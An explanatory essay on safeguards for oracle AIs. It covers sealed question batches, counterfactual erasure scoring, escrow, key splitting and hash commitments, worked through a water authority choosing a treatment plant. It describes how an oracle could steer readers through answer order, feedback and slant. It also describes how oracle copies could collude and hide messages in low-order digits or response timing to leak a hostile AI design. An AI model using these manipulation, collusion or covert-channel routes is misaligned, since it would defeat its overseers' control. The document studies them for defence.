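# Delaying and Randomizing the Release of an Oracle AI's Answers

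## How a series of harmless answers can steer the people who read them

An oracle AI is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions, leaving people to do everything else. Researchers have discussed this design for well over a decade as a way to get useful work from a system too powerful, or too poorly understood, to trust with direct control of anything. But answers that look harmless one at a time may together lead their readers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Delaying and randomizing the release of the answers is a safeguard against this. The operator, the person or organization asking the questions, seals the answers, holds them back for review, and then randomly chooses who reads which answers and in what order.

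### Why answering questions looked safe

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the best-known early treatment, starts from the premise that machines could probably become more intelligent than humans, so a machine with flawed goals might one day have great power to shape the future according to them. Solving that problem in general had turned out to be harder than people expected, and making an oracle safe is a smaller problem. Unlike an AI that acts on its own, an oracle affects the world only through a person, who can get a second opinion on an answer, ignore it or throw it away.

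The idea is still current. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a mathematical paper written with help from an AI assistant, connects it to the "Scientist AI" programme, which aims to build systems that make predictions but never act.

Even a perfectly sealed oracle can affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, grant that the box never leaks but point out that the AI might still trick its controllers, feign benevolence, offer bribes, or give answers whose effects slowly work in its favour. In their simple model, the oracle picks one output from a list, at least one of the outputs would eventually lead people to release it, and release carries the highest reward, so an oracle that maximises reward picks such an output. They don't claim to know that one exists. They assume the worst because a design that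 holds up under that assumption should hold up under milder ones too. (They also mention informal role-playing games in which a person playing the oracle talked a supervisor into release surprisingly often, though such games are weak evidence about machines.) *Dreams of Friendliness*, an early essay on the question, similarly but more bluntly objects that a powerful optimizer that doesn't share human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

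The definition of an oracle doesn't require it to have a plan, and many question-answering systems have none. The usual argument that an oracle might still steer people is based on how it is rewarded. Suppose developers train an oracle to get as many questions right as possible over a year. Easier questions next month would raise that total, as better answers would, so training may favour answers that nudge people towards asking easier questions.

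An oracle can also steer people through its forecasts, because some forecasts help to bring about what they predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) treats this as a central difficulty for oracles. Suppose an oracle forecasts that a growing district will need 90 million litres of water a day in 2045. The district builds enough capacity for 90 million, the extra supply allows more housing, and demand reaches 90 million. A forecast of 70 million might have come true in the same way. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* points out, a predictor scored against what actually happens can, at least in principle, pick whichever self-fulfilling answer gives it the better score, and it would not have to say anything false to do so.

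### Safe answers, dangerous pairs

One obvious precaution is to check every answer before anyone reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a strict version, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list L of answers the operator believes are safe. One way to build L is to estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones. At the extreme, L contains only "yes" and "no", and it is hard to see how either word could persuade anyone to do anything.

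When an operator asks more than once, the answers may be unsafe in combination even if every answer in L is safe alone. That is, some pairs in L × L, the set of all ordered pairs of answers from L, may be unsafe. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the operator is confident that no 5-bit message can do harm, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. The operator therefore asks one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is one of 32 harmless strings, but joining them produces a 10-bit message that nobody has judged safe. If one of the 1,024 possible messages is dangerous and both oracles would gain from the harm, each can supply its half, and an inspector who checks either half alone will find nothing wrong.

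Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one exception. If the operator can verify the first half by itself, the operator may run the first oracle, reward it, and shut it down before turning to the second. This fails when nobody can tell whether the first half is right until the second half has arrived. A single oracle raises the same problem if its reward depends on several questions, since it might then give a series of outputs that are each safe alone but dangerous in combination. They therefore insist that the reward be episodic. An episode is the span over which the operator computes the reward, and the oracle's score for an answer must not depend on anything that happens after the episode ends.

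The argument shows that checking answers one at a time is not enough, but it doesn't show how common the dangerous combinations are. They could be very rare. Even so, the operator can't rule them out by listing every possible series, because there are too many. With 32 permitted answers to each of 12 questions, there are 32¹² possible series, a little over 10¹⁸, and answers in ordinary prose allow vastly more, so reviewers can only examine the series that the oracle actually produces.

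The pairs in L × L are also ordered, so "a, then b" and "b, then a" are different members, and one could be harmful while the other is not. The order is a technicality for a 10-bit code, but it may matter when a person is reading reports.

### A water authority with twelve questions

Suppose a water authority has to replace its ageing treatment works. It puts 12 questions to an oracle, 4 advisers read the answers, and a board decides on their advice. Two designs are in the running: a conventional works with sand filters, and a membrane plant, which forces water through very fine synthetic sheets. The questions are these:

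1. How long will the present works go on meeting the drinking-water standard?
2. How much water will the district need in 2045?
3. How long would each design take to build?
4. What would each design cost to build?
5. What would each design cost to run?
6. Which suppliers could deliver each design on time?
7. What contract terms do those suppliers usually obtain?
8. How often has each design failed elsewhere?
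9. How would each design cope with a long drought?
10. How would each design cope with a new contaminant?
11. What would each design do to household bills?
12. How many years would a refurbishment add to the life of the present works?

Now suppose the oracle's answers favour one membrane supplier, for whatever reason. The answer to question 1 is that the works has about six years left. The answer to question 3 is that sand filters would take eight years to build and membranes four, so the advisers stop considering sand filters. The answer to question 6 is that only one membrane supplier has room for another order before the six years run out. The answer to question 7 is that this supplier normally gets an exclusive 25-year operating contract. By then the contract looks like a condition of the only option left, and the advisers recommend accepting it.

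All four answers may be true, and a fact-checker would pass each of them. Question 12 was on the list from the start. If the advisers had read about the 25-year contract first, they would probably have looked for alternatives, and the six-year deadline would have prompted them to ask whether it could be extended to twelve.

This is sequenced influence, which means steering readers with several answers that are each harmless when judged alone. The plan is also order-dependent, because it works only if the advisers read the answers to questions 1, 3, 6 and 7 in that order.

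### Four routes of influence

The contract plan uses only one of at least four ways that a series of answers can steer people. Distinguishing them is useful because a measure that blocks one may have no effect on another.

In the example above, the order of the answers steers the advisers. Shuffling the twelve facts leaves their content the same but changes which question each adviser has in mind when a given fact arrives, and which options he or she has already dropped. Psychologists have run many experiments on how order and repetition affect human judgement, and any estimate of the size of this effect in practice depends on their results. An adviser who takes notes and rereads all twelve answers before forming a view should be less exposed than one who settles each point as it comes.

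Rereading does not help when people act between answers. Suppose the authority releases one answer a week. After the first, the board cuts the maintenance budget for the old filters, which seems sensible for equipment with six years left. Eleven weeks later, the advisers learn that a refurbishment would have added ten years if maintenance had continued. By then, the world has changed as well as the advisers' opinions. Even a reader with a perfect memory and no biases would face a worse set of choices, and an oracle that could predict the budget cut could have relied on it.

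To adapt its answers to its readers, the oracle needs feedback from them, and in ordinary use their next question always provides it. Suppose an adviser balks at the building cost of the membrane plant and asks a worried follow-up question. The oracle now knows what worries the adviser, and can give the running costs in pence per household per week instead of millions of pounds a year. Both figures are correct. The oracle does not need to plan this in advance, since it can adjust each answer to the response it got to the last one, as a salesman does.

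That leaves slant, a small lean in the same direction in every answer, which needs neither timing nor feedback. As an invented example, suppose an adviser starts undecided, at 50% for membranes, and each answer multiplies the odds by 1.15. One answer takes the adviser to about 53%, which hardly anyone would notice. Twelve answers multiply the odds by 1.15¹², or about 5.4, and take the adviser to 84%. Shuffling the answers would make no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. This assumes that the adviser treats each answer as independent evidence. An adviser who noticed that all 12 came from one source with the same slant would discount the later ones and end up well short of 84%.

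Slant is also the route with the closest parallel in today's systems. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbots, reviews evidence that most larger language models lean slightly to the political left on average, and that such leanings can affect users who aren't aware of them. These leanings can arise without anyone planning them, and they can vary by issue, so one model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.

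Answers can also be slanted through their tone and level of detail. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate claims on a scale from 0 to 100% before and after reading an AI-generated response. The researchers varied only how detailed the responses were and how confident they sounded. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes of belief, while very confident ones strengthened or weakened people's views but reversed fewer of them. An oracle could therefore favour membranes over sand filters by describing membranes in detail and with moderate confidence, and giving sand filters two hesitant sentences, even if every statement was accurate. A reviewer who saw only one such answer would struggle to identify it as biased.

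### How strongly AI systems can move beliefs now

All of this matters only if written answers influence people, and experiments suggest that they do. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views in experiments. In one study of policy issues with 25,982 participants, fixed passages of AI-written text moved opinion by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for human-written text. In another study, with 76,977 participants, live conversation with AI moved opinion by 12 points. The result for fixed passages is relevant to an oracle because it shows that text can persuade without adapting to the reader. A smaller experiment is closer to the water authority's situation. In it, 108 people worked on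 realistic tasks with long documents, and AI sabotage raised their error rate by 40 points within half an hour.

Awareness may not protect readers much. Bengio and colleagues also describe a study in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of slanted AI suggestions. Their beliefs moved by 13 points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the slant. Labelling text as AI-generated has not reduced its effect either.

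The strongest results come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants rated a policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including world champions, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them by a further 4.6 points. When professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

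Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human message lengths and typing speeds, the number fell to about 12, and their lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which they had heard. Twelve answers of several pages each would contain far more than 37 claims, so these results add an empirical argument for keeping an oracle's answers short to the theoretical one from the low-bandwidth design.

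The AI systems' average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is some comfort if a board will decide next year, but very little if it meets this Friday. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, which is the most important question for a series of answers.

These figures don't transfer directly to an oracle. The systems in the preprint had instructions to persuade people using a strategy that earlier research had found effective. An oracle with its own plan would have to come up with both the aim and the method itself. The closest experiment is in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 participants. In one condition, the researchers didn't direct the model to use manipulative techniques, but they still gave it a covert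 goal.

The participants also differ from the advisers. They were mostly online volunteers with nothing at stake in the policies they discussed, and Bengio and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory face greater consequences for being wrong and hear competing views. Evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective in the real world remains limited. Water engineers advising on a works they will have to run are probably harder to influence than survey-takers. But they would have chosen the source of the answers for its greater knowledge. The experiments seem to show that influence on the scale of the slant example is possible, but they leave open how likely it is.

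### The protocol in outline

To guard against sequenced influence, the operator fixes a batch of questions in advance, and the oracle answers all of them before anyone sees an answer. The operator then ends the session, so that nothing the readers do can reach the oracle or count towards its reward. A custodian holds the sealed answers until stated conditions for release are met, and reviewers examine them during this hold. A random draw then decides the order in which the answers are released and which adviser reads which. An urgent route covers decisions that can't wait. The idea of ending the session before release comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke's work on the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. The case for shuffling rests on experiments with human readers, and the case for sealing answers, holding them and drawing lots rests largely on institutions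 that already do these things for quite different purposes. Nobody appears to have tested the whole combination on an oracle AI.

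## Fixing the questions and ending the oracle's session before release

Before the oracle answers anything, the water authority writes out all 12 questions, agrees on the wording and closes the list. It then puts question 1 to the oracle, seals the answer unread, resets the oracle so that it keeps no memory of the exchange, and moves on to question 2. After question 12, the authority ends the session before anyone has read an answer.

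Because the authority wrote every question before the oracle gave its first answer, the oracle can't learn from follow-up questions how the advisers reacted. It could still guess their concerns. If it knows a lot about water boards, it may expect this one to worry about building costs and frame its answers to suit. But a guess based on boards in general is less precise than feedback from this one.

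Resetting limits what the oracle knows about the rest of the batch. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require the same property, which they call statelessness, of the system they propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system's output depends only on the current query, and no writable memory survives from one query to the next. The drawback is that every question has to make sense by itself. "Which suppliers could deliver each design on time?" doesn't, because "on time" depends on the answer to question 1, so the authority has to replace "on time" with a specific date.

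The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an extreme version, an oracle that can only say yes or no and whose operators reset it after every answer. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asks whether even that oracle could smuggle out a dangerous message. He concludes that it may be possible in principle and that nobody knows whether it could work in practice.

### Why delay alone is not enough

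Holding the answers back does not do all this on its own. Suppose the authority scores the oracle at the end of the year on how accurate its answers turned out to be, and holds them for six weeks. The answers then have 46 weeks instead of 52 to change what happens, but the incentive is the same, since the oracle can still raise its year-end score with an answer that leads the board to do something predictable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the general point that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable.

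If the oracle's reward is final before anyone reads its answers, nothing a reader does can change that reward, whether the answers are held for a day or ten years.

A steep discount on future reward is a poor substitute for fixing the questions and ending the session before release. Suppose reward counts for a tenth as much with each week of delay, so that a reward six weeks away counts for a millionth of its full value. A chain of short-term gains can still have the effect of a long-term plan. If an answer that prompts an easier question next week gains the oracle more than it loses, even after the discount, the same will be true next week and the week after. The oracle never looks more than seven days ahead, but within months the authority is asking only the questions that the oracle finds easy. Making the episode very short doesn't necessarily help either. Rubi and Johannes point out in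 *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that if the reward depends on how unresolved predictions look when the episode closes, an answer can start to influence that outlook immediately. However short the episode is, it has to end before anyone reads the answer.

If the operator always switches the oracle off before anyone sees an answer, the oracle has no incentive to manipulate people, but Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that it also has no incentive to be useful.

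### The counterfactual oracle

Their solution is to score the oracle only in randomly chosen cases where nobody reads the answer. They call such a case an erasure event. When it occurs, a machine stores the answer out of sight, waits for the facts to come in from a source fixed in advance, and scores the answer against them. In all other cases the oracle gets nothing, its episode ends, and people then read what it wrote. The reward is

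R = I_E · S(F, o)

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, E is the erasure event, I_E is 1 if E happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a scoring rule. S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. Writing 𝔼 for expected value and P for probability, the expected reward for an answer o is

𝔼(R | o) = P(E) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E)

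because the cases without erasure contribute zero. One common proper scoring rule is minus the squared error, −(F − o)². Its expected value splits into two parts:

𝔼(−(F − o)² | E) = −Var(F | E) − (𝔼(F | E) − o)²

The variance term measures how uncertain F is when nobody reads the answer, so o can't affect that term. The other term is zero when o = 𝔼(F | E) and negative otherwise. So the best answer is 𝔼(F | E), the forecast for a world in which nobody ever sees the forecast.

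The same argument works for a family of rules. Armstrong and O'Rourke use S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex, differentiable function. If F has mean m, the expected score is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. This tangent lies below g everywhere except at o, so the expected score is highest when o = m.

Take the self-fulfilling forecast of water demand in 2045, ignoring for now how long the oracle would have to wait. Suppose that if nobody read a forecast, demand would be 70 or 90 million litres a day with equal probability. An answer of 80 would be off by 10 either way and score −100. An answer of 90 would score 0 or −400 with equal probability, an average of −200. With an erasure probability of 1 in 20, the expected reward is −5 for answering 80 and −10 for answering 90, so the oracle does better by answering 80. It gets no credit for a forecast of 90 coming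 true when people read it.

The probability of erasure multiplies every answer's expected reward by the same factor, so it could be 1 in 1,000 without changing which answer is best. However, the oracle must not be able to influence the draw. Under this rule, an erased answer gets a negative score and an unerased one gets zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by avoiding erasure. Adding a large constant to the score wouldn't fix this, because the oracle would then gain by seeking erasure.

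Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a toy problem with 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was erased before anyone saw it, the companies' profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When the forecast was public, a company's profit was 70% of that value plus 60% of the oracle's forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The oracle was a small neural network that learned only from the cases where the forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the public ones.

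Some error remains because an oracle that has learned the unannounced profit p will forecast p, while the announced profit will be 0.7p + 0.6p = 1.3p, or 30% higher. The mean squared error over the 26 companies is about 19. An oracle scored on public results would instead learn to give the self-fulfilling forecast, which solves o = 0.7p + 0.6o and equals 1.75p. For the company that would have made 6 without a forecast, it would announce 10.5, and the company would then make 10.5.

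The experiment confirms that the scoring works as the algebra predicts. It can't show that a capable system would refrain from manipulation, because a network with one hidden layer and no ability to plan wouldn't have manipulated anyone anyway. It also shows a drawback for readers, who receive an answer describing a world where they didn't receive it and have to work out for themselves how much publishing it will change things.

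Bengio and colleagues deal with self-fulfilling forecasts differently. Their predictor estimates what would happen if each possible forecast were published, and separate software then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using explicit criteria that people can audit. If none would come true, the software can pick the one that comes closest. Readers get a forecast that accounts for its own publication, but somebody becomes responsible for choosing which future to announce. The authority would have to decide openly between 70 and 90 million litres, which is arguably the board's job anyway.

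A third approach is to give the system a model of a world in which nobody reads its answer. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) has the designer write a deliberately altered model of the world. The system works out the best action in the altered world and then takes that action in the real one. One of Holtman's examples is a counterfactual oracle. Rubi and Johannes note that nobody can check a forecast about a purely imagined world, so training may favour versions that are easy to predict over accurate ones. Erasure has the advantage that the answer sometimes does go unread, so those forecasts can be checked.

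### One draw for the whole batch

With 12 questions, the authority could draw separately for each answer or once for the batch. Separate draws, each with a 1 in 20 chance of erasing an answer, would leave a 46% chance of losing at least one. They would also undermine the scoring. If a draw erased only the answer on building times, the advisers would still read the other 11, which might influence which plant the authority builds and how quickly. The machine would then score the erased answer against a building time that the oracle might have influenced.

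A single draw avoids this. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure event, with the reward

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

The advisers get either all 12 answers or, 1 time in 20, none. This rule is difficult to work under, and the authority has to plan for it by keeping enough ordinary engineering advice available to manage without the oracle.

The authority also has to avoid repeating a question after the answer is erased. Suppose the draw erases a forecast and the authority puts the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle anticipates this, it is no longer predicting a world without oracle forecasts. Its best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), where E₁ is the erasure of its own answer, and in that world people probably read the second oracle's answer. The authority wanted 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the forecast for a world where the second answer is erased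 too and neither oracle has any influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators will comply, since people who wanted an answer enough to ask will want it just as much after an erasure, and may ask again in different words without thinking of it as the same question.

The same leak can occur between organizations. Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies asking their own counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other one. Suppose two such oracles make forecasts for the toy company that would have made 6, and the public reacts to whichever forecast it sees. If oracle B predicts 6, oracle A's best forecast is 7.8. B's best response to that is 8.88, and A's best response to 8.88 is about 9.5. When erasures are rare, the two forecasts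 settle close to 10.5, the self-fulfilling figure that the design was meant to prevent. An authority can use one draw for all its own oracles, but it can't make a neighbouring authority use the same one.

### Questions that a machine cannot score

Erasure works only if a machine can determine the right answer without anyone reading the oracle's. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment in the erased cases.

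Several of the authority's questions fail this test. The authority will build one design at most, so the forecasts of building time and cost for the other can never be checked against actual results. The new contaminant in question 10 may never appear. The demand forecast would keep its episode open until 2045. Questions 7 and 8, on suppliers' usual contract terms and on failures elsewhere, are much better, because a machine could check the answers against records that exist regardless of what the authority does.

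Some of the other questions can be reworded so that their answers can be scored. The authority can ask about next summer's peak demand, or about completion dates for named membrane plants already under construction in other districts. These questions are less interesting, but this oracle has no reason to answer a question well if the answer can't be scored. The quality of the answers people read is therefore limited by how well the unread ones are scored.

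Questions of judgement are harder still, since no source contains the answer to "which design is better for this district?" Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the research project that the oracle recommends and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice performs. This method belongs to their other design, the oracle restricted to a list of permitted answers. People have to read the advice and act on it before the operator can determine the reward, so although the method may be a sensible way to score advice, it restores the incentive that this step is supposed to remove.

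### The cost of asking everything in advance

People usually decide what to ask next by looking at the last answer. Suppose the authority first asks, "Could a refurbishment keep the works running until 2040?" If the answer is yes, it wants to know whether refurbishment would cost less than a quarter of the price of a new works. If the answer is no, it wants to know whether a neighbouring authority could cover the shortfall. Each of those questions also has two possible follow-ups. The authority would ask 3 questions in a three-round conversation, but it would have to write 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 beforehand to cover every branch.

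Asking k rounds of yes/no questions requires writing 2ᵏ − 1 questions in advance, which is 1,023 for ten rounds. The number grows faster if each answer can take more values. With 32 possible answers, three rounds require 1 + 32 + 1,024 = 1,057 questions. If the oracle answers in ordinary prose, nobody could write a follow-up question for every possible answer.

These are worst cases, since real follow-ups overlap a lot. For example, the authority would want to know about neighbouring supplies whatever it heard about refurbishment. To spare the advisers some reading, the custodian could open only the 3 answers on the branch that applies and destroy the other 4 unread. But this fixes the order in which people read the answers, so the authority couldn't also shuffle them.

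The more practical compromise is to allow a second or third batch of questions. Asking twelve questions in three batches of four, instead of one at a time, reduces the oracle's chances to learn from its readers from 11 to 2, because their reactions reach it only through the wording of the second and third batches. The authority can limit what the wording reveals by having someone rewrite the follow-ups in neutral language, so that "why on earth is the membrane plant so expensive?" becomes a request for a cost breakdown of both designs.

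### An oracle with goals other than its reward

The derivation assumed that the oracle maximises the reward the operator wrote down, but training doesn't guarantee this. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical data, where its predictions never affected the outcome. Several policies would do equally well on such data. One, which they call myopia, is to answer each question as accurately as possible with no other goal. A second is to maximise total accuracy over every prediction the oracle will ever make, and a third is to minimise total inaccuracy. These policies lead to different behaviour only once people use the oracle. An oracle maximising total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimising total inaccuracy benefits if people stop asking.

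Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that ordinary training produces myopia, but they know of nothing in training that favors it and no way to guarantee it. Ending the episode changes very little for an oracle with one of the other policies, because it is pursuing something the operator doesn't record. The fixed list of questions still deprives the oracle of feedback, but it would keep its incentive to manipulate.

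The most developed reply comes from the Scientist AI programme, which Yoshua Bengio leads at the nonprofit LawZero. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is unlikely to acquire preferences about outcomes. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and no training signal, even an indirect one, may depend on what happened after people used a prediction. This rules out, for example, choosing between two versions of the model by how well each performed after release. Later observations can enter a larger dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary facts about the world.

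Any operator can use part of this approach. Ending the session achieves little if the developer later trains the oracle on the advisers' ratings of its answers, because those ratings reflect how the readers reacted. Training on human ratings is common for chatbots, and Bengio and colleagues list it as a source of unintended goals because it explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them.

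To argue that such training rarely produces a dangerous predictor, they prove a bound:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training error, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. To take invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors across many queries, and that C is modest because nothing in training selects for consequences. The proof is only as strong as those two arguments, and neither R nor C has been measured. They also describe requirements for a system, with some components still unspecified, and leave deployments with several interacting predictors to future work.

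Their case differs from the water authority's. The errors they have in mind are departures from an honest estimate, mainly predictions that understate some harm. In the contract example, all four answers could be true, and the oracle steered through what each one mentioned and when. A system that only reports probabilities for statements written by other people has less room to steer this way than one that writes prose, though the choice of statements then matters a great deal. *AI Safety* (2026) treats a Scientist AI predictor as one component of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls, which seems right for any oracle whose motives depend on how its training went.

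### Coordination between copies

Resetting an oracle 12 times gives the authority 12 copies of the same system, none of which remembers the others. The copies can't exchange messages, but they may still be able to coordinate if each can work out what the others will do.

The worry rests on superrationality, the idea that two identical reasoners facing the same problem will reach the same conclusion, so each can choose as though it were choosing for both. *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, a short note on the Alignment Forum, argues that this could defeat both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs. Oracles limited to short answers could each contribute part of a design for a hostile AI, which would then reward them all.

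Two counterfactual oracles are enough for each to benefit from a dangerous design hidden in the other's answer, even if they never communicate. Oracle A earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing directly by hiding such a design there. But when A's answer is erased, people may be reading B's. If B's answer contains the design for an AI that takes control and makes A's forecast come true, A gets the highest possible score. A can do the same for B, and each can hide the design in the least significant digits of its answer, where it barely reduces accuracy.

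This trade depends on A's answer being erased while B's is read. If each answer has a separate 1 in 20 chance of being erased, people read B's answer in 95% of the cases where A can earn anything. If one draw decides for the whole batch, they never read B's answer in those cases, which is another reason to use a single draw. A single draw doesn't help against oracles run by somebody else.

The note says that whether superrational oracles would behave this way depends on their decision theory, their incentives and the operator's precautions. The behaviour also requires very strong assumptions about ability, since the oracle has to design a working AI, fit it into spare digits and count on readers to extract and run it. Still, it would be hard to detect beforehand because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, an oracle reasoning this way would behave like any other on its training examples and differ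 only when it stood to gain.

A commenter on the note describes a version in which the oracles do no strategic reasoning. Suppose one oracle predicts stock prices and another predicts crop yields, and each simulates the world as it would be without that oracle. Both might output numbers that encode the same hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, that AI has already escaped through the stock oracle's numbers and arranges the harvest so that the yields encode its source code. The crop oracle's forecast therefore correctly describes the world it was asked about. The stock oracle's forecast is correct for the same reason, with the roles reversed.

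The commenter's remedy is for each oracle to assume that its algorithm returns a blank wherever anything runs or imitates it, including inside the other oracle's model of the world. The other oracle would then be the only one in that imagined world, so it would be safe if a single oracle is safe. Another participant objected that one oracle could return a blank without the other knowing. The commenter compared the idea to simulating a universe in which every attempt to compute the millionth digit of pi returns 7, and admitted that it might be hard to define formally what counts as an attempt.

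A simpler precaution is for the authority to round the oracle's numbers. Twelve numbers given to eight significant figures can carry about 317 bits (about 26 each). Rounding them to two figures reduces this to about 78 bits, which leaves far less room for a hidden message. The authority loses very little by rounding, because treatment works are not designed to the nearest litre.

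## Sealing the answers and choosing how long to hold them

After the last question, the water authority has 12 answers that nobody has read. Its staff are eager to read them, so the authority gives the sealed answers to the custodian. This arrangement is called escrow.

### A custodian who decides nothing

Lawyers and businesses have long used arrangements like this. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, describe a third party who passes information only to named recipients and only in circumstances fixed beforehand. Software developers, for example, may deposit a program's source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt. Ayres and Unkovic note that in practice escrow agents usually have no discretion over release. The agent has to be trustworthy, but the job is mostly clerical, so a notary with no clients in the water industry could do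 it.

The condition for release should be a date. Conditions that depend on somebody's agreement can keep a deposit sealed forever, as happened in Nebraska. From 2001, people in civil disputes over money could deposit secret settlement offers with the state, which took effect only if the two sides' offers overlapped. According to Ayres and Unkovic, litigants deposited 252 offers and settled one case, apparently because the other side usually deposited nothing. The state dropped the scheme in 2004. A private company, Cybersettle, used a similar mechanism in more than 250,000 cases, so the idea can work. But if the authority released its answers only when all 4 advisers agreed they were ready, one reluctant adviser could block the release indefinitely.

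The authority also has to choose the date before the answers exist. If the rule were "six weeks after the last answer arrives", an oracle could push the release past a board meeting by taking ten days over question 12. Similarly, statistics offices announce publication dates for inflation or employment figures long before they know the figures, which makes it harder for a government to hold back bad ones.

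Response times can also carry a message. If staff can see the minute of the day at which each answer arrives, each arrival time can carry up to 10.5 bits. Twelve arrival times can carry up to about 126 bits, more than the 78 that remained after the authority rounded the oracle's numbers. The machine that runs the oracle should therefore record no times, seal whatever it has at a fixed deadline, and treat a missing answer as a blank.

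To stop one person from opening the answers alone, the machine encrypts them and divides the key. Suppose the key is a number. The machine draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives one point on the line to each of three people: the notary, the authority's auditor and an engineer from another district. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point is useless, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems make this exactly true by using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being willing to cheat, there is about a 0.7% chance that at least two are. The chance of losing the answers is also about 0.7% if each person independently has a 5% chance of losing their point. Three people from the same office would be much less independent.

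If the authority uses erasure events, it has to draw at random whether to erase a batch before anyone opens the escrow, because Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring fails if anyone, even a reviewer, sees an erased answer. The custodian sends an erased batch straight to the scoring machine.

Escrow can also keep the authority's engineers independent of the oracle. Ayres and Unkovic's main proposal is an escrow for harassment complaints that releases an allegation only when others have accused the same person. Later accusers don't know that an earlier complaint exists, so matching details make each account more credible. Similarly, the engineers could seal their estimates of building times before anyone reads the oracle's. If the engineers and the oracle both estimated four years for membranes, the advisers would know that neither had copied the other, though both might have relied on the same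 trade journal.

### Proving that nobody changed an answer

The custodian could still alter an answer, or the authority could swap an embarrassing one for something milder. A cryptographic hash function guards against this. It turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a good modern function. The authority publishes the 12 hashes when it seals the answers. On release, anyone can hash the opened answers and check that the results match the published hashes.

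Short answers can be guessed from their hashes. If the demand forecast is a two-digit number of millions of litres, there are only 90 possibilities, and an outsider could hash them all and find the match. The machine therefore attaches a long random number to each answer before hashing it, and the custodian reveals that number when the answer is released. The random number must not come from the oracle, which could use it to hide a message.

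Each answer should have its own hash, computed from the answer and the wording of its question. With a single hash for the whole batch, nobody could check the first answer until the last one was released.

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, publishes hashes in this way in a public ledger of flaws that those models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 the ledger listed 7,349 findings, each with a hash made by the standard function SHA-3-512. Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the maintainers privately and give them time to fix it before publishing the details, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Before Anthropic notifies a maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating once it has sent the report, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If Anthropic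 withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list with a note. The water authority should copy this last rule, since otherwise it could quietly drop an answer it disliked.

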